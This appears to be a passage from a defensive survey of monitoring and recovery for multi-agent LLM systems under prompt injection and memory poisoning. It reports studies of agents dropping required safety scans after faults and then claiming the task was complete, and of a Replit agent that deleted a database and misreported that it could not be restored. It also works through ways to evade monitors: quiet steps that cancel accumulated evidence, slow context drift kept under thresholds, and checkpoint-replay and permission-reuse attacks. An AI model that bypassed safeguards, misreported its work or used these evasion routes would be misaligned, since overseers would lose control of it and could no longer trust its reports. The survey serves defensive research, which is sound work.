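Holding an email may delay a good run, but the system can send it once the check is complete. Replaying in a copy uses more computing power but keeps the original available, which is also the main advantage of choosing between complete runs. The copy must not send emails or write to shared memory. Deleting memories, replacing agents and rolling back without keeping the original all need stronger alarms. Shutting a run down always loses the task, and at this precision it would stop about 60 runs for each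 attack it prevented.

*AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that reacts to smaller signs of trouble when an agent is about to do something destructive than when it is only gathering information. This fits the cost rule, because a larger *A* lowers the precision needed. A language model confirms the high-risk cases, and the system then chooses the least disruptive response available.

Checks still have to be quick. At 1.7% precision, 100,000 runs produce about 5,700 alarms, of which 95 are correct. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 474 hours, or five hours for every attack found.

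A second automated check could filter out false alarms before anyone acts on them. If it confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, precision would rise from 1.7% to about 23%, enough to justify a rollback in the example. But the false alarms are clean runs that the first detector misclassified, so another model reading the same text might wrongly confirm far more than 5% of them. Evidence from an independent source would be more useful.

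If a weak alarm occurs at step 9 of the supplier run, the system should hold the report, suspend use of the note about supplier A and check the certificate with its issuer. If the certificate is valid, the system has good grounds to return to step 2 and exclude the poisoned page. If the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, the writer can finish the report, having lost only the time the lookup took.

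## How should alarms be set over a long run?

The break-even rules treat an alarm as a single event, but a monitor that checks every step has a new chance to be wrong each time. Suppose it flags 1% of clean steps and its errors are independent. The chance that a clean run of *n* steps has no false alarm is 0.99^*n*, which shrinks quickly:

| Steps in the run | Clean runs with a false alarm, % | Per-step rate that would limit this to 1% |
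|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 0.084% |
| 100 | 63 | 0.010% |
| 500 | 99 | 0.002% |

To interrupt only 1% of clean 100-step runs, the monitor could flag no more than about one clean step in 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 clean steps without a false alarm to be 95% sure the rate is that low.

Waiting for two alarms in a row is much less effective against false alarms when the detector's errors cluster. They probably do, because whatever confused the detector at one step is often still in the context at the next. Suppose the false alarm rate is 1% per step. If errors are independent, only about 1% of clean 100-step runs have two consecutive false alarms. If the overall rate is the same but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 40% of clean runs have at least one false alarm and 22% have two in a row.

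### What a delay costs

A stricter rule also takes longer to catch a real attack. In the supplier run, the poisoned page arrives at step 3, and the repair grows with every step until the alarm:

| Alarm after step | Steps to replay | What the latest step added to the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The page is in the searcher's context |
| 4 | 2 | The analyst's draft repeats the claim |
| 5 | 3 | The delivery costs come from an infected agent |
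| 6 | 4 | The checker has approved the claim |
| 7 | 5 | The note is in shared memory |
| 8 | 6 | The email has gone out |
| 9 | 7 | The writer has begun a false report |
| 12 | 10 | The company has the false report |

The replay grows by one step at a time, but the damage jumps at steps 7 and 8, when the claim leaves the agents' contexts. If the detector flags each corrupted step independently with probability 0.5, a system that acts on the first alarm has a 94% chance of catching the attack by step 6, before the note exists. Waiting for two alarms in a row lowers that chance to 50%.

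Since a missed attack costs more there, the threshold can be lower just before an agent sends an email or writes to memory.

### Evidence as a bet

A better approach than counting alarms is to accumulate evidence in a way that limits false alarms over the whole run. In *Learn then Bet*, the evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it:

new evidence = old evidence × *s*^*x* / (1 − *b* + *bs*)

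Here *x* is 1 if the monitor fires at that step and 0 otherwise. The reference rate, *b*, is how often the monitor may fire in a clean run, and *s*, a number above 1, sets the size of the bet. For example, with *b* = 0.01 and *s* = 99, the evidence grows 50-fold when the monitor fires and falls by about half when it does not. The system intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 0.01.

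If the monitor stays quiet for the first two steps of the supplier run and then fires at steps 3 and 4, the evidence goes from 1 to 0.51, 0.26, 12.8 and 638, and the system intervenes at step 4. If the monitor misses step 4 but fires again at step 5, the evidence reaches 322 and the system intervenes at step 5. A single false alarm cannot stop a run, because it multiplies the evidence by only 50.

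False alarms are limited because the bet is fair. If the monitor fires with probability exactly *b*, the average multiplier is (*bs* + 1 − *b*)/(1 − *b* + *bs*) = 1. The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games without borrowing. Whatever rule the gambler uses to stop, the average final amount cannot exceed $1. If the chance of ever reaching $100 were more than 1%, a gambler who stopped there would end with more than $1 on average. So that chance is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, which is known as Ville's inequality.

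The argument holds even if the steps are dependent, as long as the chance of firing, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below *b* at every step. An honest but unusual task could break this condition. If the monitor fires on half of the steps in such a run, the evidence will almost certainly pass 100.

*Learn then Bet* relaxes the condition by requiring only that, at each point where the system may intervene, the average of these chances since the start of the run is below *b*. It also allows a share ε of clean runs to violate this weaker condition, which raises the limit on false alarms from α to α + ε.

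A monitor learned from past runs needs two more assumptions. The first is exchangeability within each class, meaning that swapping a future successful run with a past one would not change the probabilities, and likewise for failing runs. A new model or kind of task could violate this assumption. The second is stability, meaning that leaving one run out of the learning data has little effect on the monitor's expected behavior in most runs.

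### A test on failing runs

The experiment in *Learn then Bet* concerned ordinary failure, not attacks. A coding agent using Ministral 3 8B attempted the 300 software repairs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The team learned a monitor from 180 of these runs and tested it on the other 120. A language model proposed warning signs such as tool errors and repeated actions, which the team expanded into 5,356 yes-or-no conditions. A search then chose seven rules, and the monitor fires at a step if any of them holds:

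1. The agent repeated failed actions at least eight times in the last 50 steps.
2. All eight steps in a window that ended eight steps ago contain signs of difficulty, such as the word "stuck".
3. The agent repeated failed actions at least twice in the last five steps.
4. A five-step window that ended eight steps ago contains more than two tool errors, or the run is too short to have such a window.
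5. The agent had made fewer than three edits by eight steps ago.
6. The agent had repeated failed actions fewer than 32 times by two steps ago, and repeated any action fewer than twice in its first 50 steps.
7. At least two tool errors occurred in the first 20 steps, but no more than two tests failed in the last 16 steps and fewer than eight in the first 50.

The sixth rule seems backwards, since it fires when the agent rarely repeats itself. Readable rules at least make such oddities visible.

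| | Learning runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 46 of 146 | 29 of 98 |
| Successful runs stopped | 1 of 34 | 3 of 22 |
| Tokens saved, % | 38.80 | 34.46 |

In the test, stopping early preserved 19 of the 22 successes and used about two thirds of the tokens, which gave 32% more successes per token. The monitor's stops were correct 91% of the time, but stopping runs at random would have been correct about 82% of the time, because 82% of the runs would have failed anyway.

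The false-alarm rate was 13.6% (3 of 22) even though α was 0.01. This does not contradict the theory, because the team also set ε to 0.1 and the full guarantee adds a term for learning from limited data. With 34 successful learning runs, the simpler of the paper's two formulas for that term puts it at 36% or more at 95% confidence, even with perfect stability. The exact formula can give a lower figure. With so few cases, the observed rate is also compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 35%.

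The learned settings make this a slow alarm. The reference rate was 0.78, so the evidence grew by 6.5% at each step where the monitor fired and fell by 23% at each step where it did not. The evidence takes at least 73 steps to reach 100, although the system was allowed to intervene from step 50. In a 12-step job like the supplier run, the evidence could not exceed 2.14.

In two of the paper's case studies, the evidence was identical: the monitor fired on every step, and the system stopped the run at step 73. One agent was repeating an edit that could not work because the text it was trying to replace was not in the file. The other had already changed the file permissions that the task was about, and would have succeeded. The team chose these cases because their stopping times were closest to the median for their class. The median was therefore apparently 73, the earliest step at which the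 system could stop a run, so the monitor must have fired on every step in at least half of the stopped runs.

### When an attacker chooses the evidence

The same method could accumulate evidence of an attack if it learned from clean and corrupted runs instead of successful and failing ones. The limit on false alarms would still hold if future clean runs resembled the ones it learned from. But detection would no longer be guaranteed, because that guarantee assumes future corrupted runs resemble past ones, and an attacker can choose how the next attack looks.

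An attacker who knew the experiment's settings could easily exploit them, because one quiet step cancels slightly more than four steps on which the monitor fires. An attacker who keeps every fifth step quiet can set off the monitor on the other four indefinitely without the evidence ever building up.

An attacker can also wait for the evidence to fall before acting. After 50 quiet steps, it would be so low that the monitor would have to fire 281 times in a row to bring it up to 100. A defender can prevent this by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls lower, but the resets make false alarms more likely, so the defender needs a higher threshold. A threshold of 500/0.01 = 50,000 is enough to keep the same 1% limit over a clean run of 500 steps, and reaching it from 1 takes 171 firing steps. A more selective monitor with a larger bet would be much faster, but only if corrupted steps look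 different from clean ones.

Attacks are also much rarer than failures were in this test. If one run in 100 were corrupted and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the system's stops would be correct.

### How slow drift escapes a threshold

Some attacks are gradual enough to leave almost no evidence at any one step. GT-MCP, the context controller of Jamshidi and colleagues, measures drift by comparing the context after an update with the context just before it. Each accepted update becomes part of the reference for the next one, so an attacker who changes the context slowly also shifts the reference.

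The paper's measure of drift, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when two contexts have no topics in common. Its square root is a distance in the mathematical sense, so the direct distance between two contexts is never greater than the sum of the steps between them. If the recovery threshold is 0.01 bits, an unflagged update can cover a distance of at most √0.01 = 0.1. The greatest possible distance is 1, so replacing the whole context takes at least ten unflagged updates.

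The exact number depends on the route. Suppose that a context is entirely about one topic and the attacker wants it to be entirely about another. If an update changes the second topic's share from *p* to *q*, the drift is

*H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − [*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*)]/2

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). If the attacker uses the full allowance each time, the second topic's share rises to 2%, 7%, 14%, 23%, 33%, 45%, 57%, 68%, 78%, 87%, 94%, 98% and finally 100%. The replacement takes 13 updates, and none of them triggers recovery. Ten are not enough because the route through the mixtures has a length of about 1.3, not 1.

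Each run in GT-MCP's evaluation included 30 turns of gradual steering, which would be more than enough for this attack, and none triggered a recovery. But the results give drift per turn, so they do not show how far the context moved in total.

The two turns that did trigger recovery had an impossibly high drift of 27.63, which is the natural logarithm of a trillion. A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives exactly this value when a context moves entirely to a topic that had no share before and the software replaces zero with one in a trillion to avoid dividing by zero. If the score was computed this way, it would react strongly to a new topic but weakly to the growth of one already present. A patient attacker could then avoid triggering recovery by building on a topic the agents were already discussing.

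### Remedies for a moving reference

The defender could compare each update with a fixed reference, add up the drift over the run, or audit the context at intervals. The table applies these checks to the two-topic attack. All the limits are invented, and the new ones are looser than 0.01 bits because honest work also changes the context over time.

| Check | When the 13-update attack triggers an alarm | What a more patient attacker can still do |
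|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous context, limit 0.01 bits | Never | Replace the context in 13 updates |
| Compare with the starting context, limit 0.1 bits | Update 4 | Hold the second topic at just under 19% indefinitely |
| Add up the distances, less 0.03 per update, limit 0.3 | Update 5 | Replace the context in about 45 updates |
| Every five updates, compare with the last audited context, limit 0.1 bits | Update 5 | Replace the context in 20 updates |

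Only the fixed reference limits the total change. But in the supplier run, the agents move, as they should, from price lists to delivery costs and then to a recommendation, so comparing against the starting context would raise many false alarms. A description of everything the task may involve would be a better reference, if someone can write one in advance.

A cumulative score has to add distances, not divergences. Because divergence is the square of a distance, an attacker who takes twice as many steps of half the size cuts the total divergence in half. The divergences of the 13 updates add up to about 0.13 bits, and those of the same change spread over 100 updates add up to less than 0.02. The distances add up to about 1.3 in both cases. GT-MCP's overall score for a run, as published, adds up drift without taking square roots, so it would penalise a slow attack less than a fast one. Without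 subtracting an allowance for honest change, the score would grow in every long run, but an attacker who stays within that allowance never adds to the score.

Audits have the same weakness as the original check if each one uses the previous audit as its reference. They work better when they compare the context with something the attacker cannot change, such as the user's original request or an outside record. This comparison matters in the supplier run, where none of the four checks would help much. The false claim is one sentence about a subject the agents might discuss anyway, so it hardly changes the mix of topics.

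### Remembering early warning signs

Another way to catch a gradual attack is to keep a record of early signs that would mean little on their own. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called ShadowMem, which keeps a security record separate from the agent's working memory. Before each action, a memory manager updates this record with anything relevant to security. A judge then reads the record and the proposed action, and either approves the action or blocks it and tells a human operator why. A single small model, Qwen3-4B, is trained with reinforcement learning to do both jobs.

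The record is short, so the total text to process grows in proportion to the run's length. If the judge reread the whole trajectory before every action, the total would grow with the square of the length, and early signs could get lost among later messages.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on two kinds of long attack. In the first, a malicious user asks for a series of tool calls that each look harmless but do damage together. ShadowMem reduced the success rate of this attack from 100.0% to 8.3%. The agent retained 94.4% of its usefulness on benign tasks and used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. In the second attack, the attacker places instructions in outside content over several turns. ShadowMem reduced the success rate to 0.0%, and usefulness was 73.0%, about the same as without a defence. ShadowMem detected most attacks near the turn when the attacker first acted, early enough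 to leave little to roll back.

These results cover only harm an agent does through its tools. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning and gradual changes in an agent's goals, so the note about supplier A is outside their scope. They also assume the attacker can watch the agent's actions but has no access to the defence.

ShadowMem's chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the run, because its judge makes a decision before every action. If the judge's errors were independent, it could wrongly block only about one action in 2,000 to interrupt no more than 5% of clean runs with 100 actions. The record can also lose information gradually. The manager writes each version from the previous version and the latest exchange, so if it leaves out a warning sign at step 4, the judge will not have it at step 9. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's behavior can influence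 the record indirectly, which gives an attacker a possible way to shape what the manager retains.

### Measuring the time to recovery

A team that changes its alarm threshold needs to measure how the change affects the total delay from the first corruption to the repair. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, a standard engineering measure, to groups of agents. It averages each agent's recovery times, then averages those results across agents. The paper's experiment used 200 runs of a system built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. The agents retrieved news articles while the software simulated drift in their reasoning and tried responses such as rollback, retrying a tool or asking a human.

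The proposal divides recovery time into detecting the drift, deciding what to do and doing it. A stricter threshold lengthens the first part, but the formula doesn't capture this delay because it starts the clock only when the system detects the fault. In the supplier run, the clock would start at step 9, although the corruption began at step 3. A system that took twice as long to notice an attack could therefore have the same score.

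Averaging across agents can also mislead. Suppose the searcher has one 60-minute recovery, and each of the other three agents has 20 one-minute recoveries. The average across agents is (60 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or almost 16 minutes, although 60 of the 61 recoveries took one minute. Because a few slow human approvals can dominate an average, Or recommends also reporting the median, which is one minute here.

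A second measure compares the recovery time with the average time between faults:

recovery ratio = 1 − mean time to recovery / mean time between faults

If the agents take 2 minutes to recover and have 50 minutes between faults, the ratio is 0.96. Under attack, the ratio depends on both how often the attacker strikes and how well the system recovers, so comparing two defences by it is valid only if they face the same attacks.

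Both measures count a recovery as complete when the agents' reasoning is coherent again. That may be reasonable for ordinary drift, where agents lose track of the task or of one another. But by step 8 of the supplier run, all four agents agree that supplier A has lost its certificate, and their work is fully consistent. Recovery from an attack should instead be timed from when the corrupted content enters until nothing the system goes on to use depends on it.

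## What cannot be undone, and can recovery itself be attacked?

Clearing the false claim from every context and memory does not remove the email from step 8 from the purchasing manager's inbox. The system's options for dealing with an external effect like this depend on the action and its consequences so far.

An effect is reversible if the system can remove it completely. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for this: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An effect is compensable if the system cannot remove it but can take a further action, at a known and limited cost, that leaves an acceptable state. If neither is possible, the effect is irreversible.

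| Action | Reversible while | Compensable while | Irreversible once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email recommending supplier B | It waits in the outbox | The manager has read it but could still act on a correction | The manager has signed a contract with no way out |
| Payment | The bank has yet to process it | The recipient or the bank will refund it, perhaps for a fee | The recipient has vanished with the money |
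| Leak of customer records | The file is still inside the company | Never | An outsider has the file |

The email and the payment can move from the left column to the right column while the system waits for an alarm. The leak skips the middle column because an outsider who has read the file still knows its contents after the system restores a backup.

Agents are poor judges of whether their actions can be undone. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database and wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that checkpoints brought it back. In the same article, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rewinding agents' changes, warns that actions outside a company's control, such as bank transfers, are harder to undo.

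You also can't reliably tell from a tool's name whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether closing a browser tab destroys unsaved text. When they reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. They also labelled 536 tools by how reversible their effects are, and classed 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe.

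### Compensating actions

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a method for compensation in databases. A saga divides a long job into small steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step is paired with a compensating action, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to planning by several agents. In one example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that needs five bookings. If the flight home is unavailable after they have made the other four, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. The cancellations compensate for the bookings but may not fully reverse them, because the traveller may still owe cancellation fees. A graph of the dependencies between bookings can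 limit the repair to the affected part of the trip.

Compensation needs preparation. Chang and Geng's system saves confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines as it makes each booking, because an agent may later lose them from its context. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) likewise treats finding the right inputs for each compensating call as a separate task.

Chang and Geng's March 2025 tests used planning problems, including one in which a family had to rearrange Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7 produced a plan that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, although its instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM keeps such constraints in external storage and has separate agents with short contexts check each plan. The failure is a good reason to keep external records, but the test only rearranged a schedule on paper, so it is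 weak evidence of how often a real cancellation would work.

A saga also starts compensating only after a step fails. In the supplier run, step 8 succeeded, so nothing would trigger compensation before the alarm at step 9. Even then, the agents' log would not show whether the manager had already called supplier B, so a useful correction would also include a question about what has happened as a result of the email.

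Undoing an agent's edit can also destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone changed a file after an agent had edited it, and restoring the saved original erased the later change in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The usual undo command in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, was worse still, because it removed a colleague's later change from the history and kept the agent's.

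*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when agents' actions interleave, compensating for one agent's rollback may require coordination with the others. Its architecture also sorts actions before they run and requires explicit authorisation for any that nobody can compensate for.

### Finding out what the agents changed

Before a system chooses a repair, it has to know which outside changes actually happened. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose et al., 2026) trains a small model to work this out. A separate detector supplies the step at which an agent may have left its task. The model works backwards from there, judging whether each step served the task, until it finds several good steps in a row. For each bad step, it lists the changes that succeeded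 and uses the tools' documentation to sort them into reversible and irreversible.

A change counts as irreversible here if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the operations and information available to it at recovery time. Deleting a file is therefore reversible only if someone kept a copy of its contents.

If the bad steps only read information, the system rolls the agent's messages back to before the trouble began. If they made any external change, even a reversible one, it passes the case and a report to a person. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic correction of reversible changes to future work.

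The method was tested on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with a planted instruction that diverted a GPT-4o agent to another task. The agent completed about 35% of the tasks (14) without the attack, none with it, and 27.5% (11) when the trained model directed a rollback. If the malicious text was still there for the agent to find again, the system added a warning. GPT-4o then completed 35.0% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% without an attack. The weaker GPT-4o mini made less use of the warning and completed 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without an attack. All of these attacks involved only reading, so there is no end-to-end result for cases where a rollback would be unsafe.

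In the supplier run, the method should hand the case to a person, because the agents had saved a note and sent an email. But the method looks for steps that do not serve the task, and every step in this run does, since the company asked the agents to compare the suppliers, review the draft and email the manager. The model could therefore judge a few steps good and stop before handing the case over.

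### Checking before an irreversible action

For an irreversible effect, the timing of a check matters more than its accuracy. Once customer records have reached an outsider, recovery cannot repair that harm (*g* = 0). The break-even precision, *c*/(*g* + *c*), is then 100%, so even a nearly perfect alarm cannot justify a rollback to repair the leak. Blocking the transfer before the records leave prevents the whole loss, and a false alarm takes only the time needed to check it.

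One way to apply this is to check whether an action can be undone before allowing it. The system in *POLAR* (2026) searches for actions that would undo a tool call, and rejects calls whose reversibility score is too low. Another way is to make the action reversible by saving the earlier state. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose second agent puts new records in a temporary store, so that an employee can undo a mistaken overwrite. Waghmare and Sufi's rules require the system to confirm that it has a copy before it acts, and to treat the change as irreversible if copying fails.

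When neither is possible, the system can ask a person, and the delays add up. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often each rule would have paused a run for approval:

| When the system asks for approval | Pauses in 1,209 clean runs | Attackers' actions paused, out of 29 | Successful clean runs with no pause, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
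| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| With extra care over outgoing requests once the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |

The last rule covered 11 more of the attackers' actions than the second, with only nine more pauses. It covered those 11 only by treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web request can carry data out. The 29 actions are also a selected group, drawn from 47 successful attacks and limited to those in which the harmful step could be identified. It is clearer how much the last rule would interrupt normal work, since about 85% of the clean runs that succeeded would have stopped at least once for approval.

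The recordings cannot show whether people would have given the right answer. If the system had asked the purchasing manager to approve an email saying that supplier A had lost its certificate, the manager would have had no reason to refuse. A human check, like an automated one, needs evidence from outside the run.

### Payments made twice and permissions used twice

Restoring a checkpoint can itself do harm outside the system. In an example from *ACRFence*, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. A service that Bob controls then crashes the agent, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again under a new reference number. The bank uses reference numbers to detect repeated requests, so it accepts the second payment and Bob receives $1,000.

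Action replay occurs when an agent repeats an external action after a restore because the restored state predates that action. Ordinary software guards against duplicates by sending an identical request each time, so the receiving service can recognise the retry. Language models cannot be relied on to produce identical requests, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change their output even with deliberate randomness turned off.

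A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used, a danger called authority resurrection. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent does so. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval, so that the approval looks unused, and tells the agent to delete another customer's data.

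*ACRFence* tested both attacks on the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B with simulated outside services. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. Reusing an approval worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals. The researchers placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action, so the results show that the attacks are possible, not how often they would occur by chance. They also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in 12 widely used agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

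The proposed defence is a replay-or-fork rule. The system logs every irreversible call in a place that a restore does not change. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same intent as a logged call and differs only in details such as the reference number, the system replays the saved response without running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run (a fork). The system also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent permission.

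The team has not built or tested this defence, and the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. Recovery from corruption would be a hard case for it, because after a rollback to step 2, the writer in the supplier run should send the manager a different recommendation. If the model classified the two emails as equivalent, because both are interim recommendations to the same person, the system would return the old confirmation and never send the new email. If the model detected the difference, the system would hold the email for a decision, which is the safer error.

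### Recovery that leaves out a safeguard

An attacker can also exploit recovery without planting any text, by making a safeguard fail and leaving the agent to find a way around it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, call the result a workflow security downgrade. For example, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. The scanner stops responding, perhaps because the attacker has used up a request quota shared with the agent. The agent switches to another tool, uploads the report without a scan and says the task is complete.

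Ma and colleagues ran seven models on 12 tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. When faults targeted the protective service, agents dropped a required protection after the fault in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because random faults hit the protective service less often. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so the run would have counted as a successful recovery if judged by task completion alone.

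Even when there was no fault, agents acted without a required safeguard in 33.5% of runs. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades, but only because it tended to ignore the safeguards from the start, as it did in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept every safeguard in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs.

Some models dropped protections more often when faults repeated. In a second experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Clearer information did not reliably help. In 68 runs, agents went ahead with unprotected operations after receiving genuine evidence that the protection was missing.

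ARGUS, the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, attaches each requirement to the effect rather than to a particular tool or sequence of steps. An agent may upload a file by any route, provided that the current version has passed a scan and the agent has permission to send it to that destination. Software outside the agent's control records this evidence and ties it to the file's exact contents, so a later edit invalidates the scan. The agent can also submit a recovery plan for a trial in an isolated copy. A plan that changes a file before backing it up fails the trial. ARGUS checks the requirements again immediately before each real effect.

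A test of 864 runs compared no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance on how to meet the requirements. Agents lost protections in 97 of the runs without enforcement and in none of the 576 runs with it. A gate that blocks every unprotected action should prevent all such losses if it works correctly, so its effect on completed tasks is more informative.

When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone. Adding guidance raised this to 21 of 33, all with protections intact. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task even with blocking alone; without enforcement, it completed all 36 but kept the protections in only 19. Agents carried out only 21 of the plans that had passed a trial, so the guidance probably helped more than the trials did.

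ARGUS initially had a weakness similar to authority resurrection. In scripted tests, the original version accepted all 112 operations whose authorisation had lapsed or changed since planning. A version that checked the current authorisation before each effect rejected all 112. These guarantees cover only actions that pass through the gate, so an unregistered tool can bypass it.

### Exhausting a system through recovery

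Recovery takes time and money, so an attacker can do harm by provoking it repeatedly. In the supplier run, each return from step 9 to step 2 repeats 7 steps. If the searcher has a 90% chance of finding the poisoned page on each attempt, the system will need 0.9/0.1 = 9 recoveries on average, which adds 63 steps to a 12-step job. If harmless text can set off the alarm, the attacker can trigger recovery without corrupting anything.

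Limiting the number of recoveries caps the extra work but gives the attacker another way to make the run fail. With at most three recoveries, the extra work cannot exceed 21 steps. However, the run fails if alarms interrupt the original attempt and all three repeats, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes BA-Agent, a system with such a limit. Before a run starts, trusted software sets aside 10% of the run's token allowance for recovery and permits three recovery attempts. All parts of the run share this reserve and nothing refills it, so an agent cannot gain more by restarting or changing its name. Recovery can begin only after the software has independently confirmed the failure and stopped ordinary work. The software also checks whether each outside action took place. It may retry an action that did not, keeps one that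 did, and never blindly repeats one whose outcome it cannot determine. That last rule should prevent the second payment to Bob.

The tests used three attacks that waste tokens. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the results were:

| Attack | Tasks completed with recovery, % | Tasks completed without recovery, % | Interrupted subtasks recovered, % | Recovery reserve used, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the context | 58 | 21 | 77 | 39 |
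| Very large tool results | 64 | 23 | 81 | 19 |
| Repeated tool errors | 55 | 31 | 59 | 32 |

The gains of 24 to 41 percentage points come from comparing BA-Agent with a version of itself that cannot recover, which does badly largely because BA-Agent's own spending limits interrupt its work. Under the strongest versions of the first and third attacks, an agent with none of these defences completed 57% and 43% of tasks, well above the 21% and 31% in the table. The full BA-Agent completed 43% and 48%, so it did worse than the undefended agent under the first attack and slightly better under the third.

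BA-Agent mainly limits token use. With the largest tool results, the undefended agent used about 913,000 tokens per task, while BA-Agent never averaged more than about 219,000 at any result size. Without an attack, the two used almost the same number of tokens, and each completed 76% of tasks.

The attacks followed fixed schedules, with no more than four injections per task. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who watches for recovery and times each interruption to waste a recovery attempt. All subtasks share the same three attempts, so such an attacker could use them up early and leave the rest of the run with no means of recovery.
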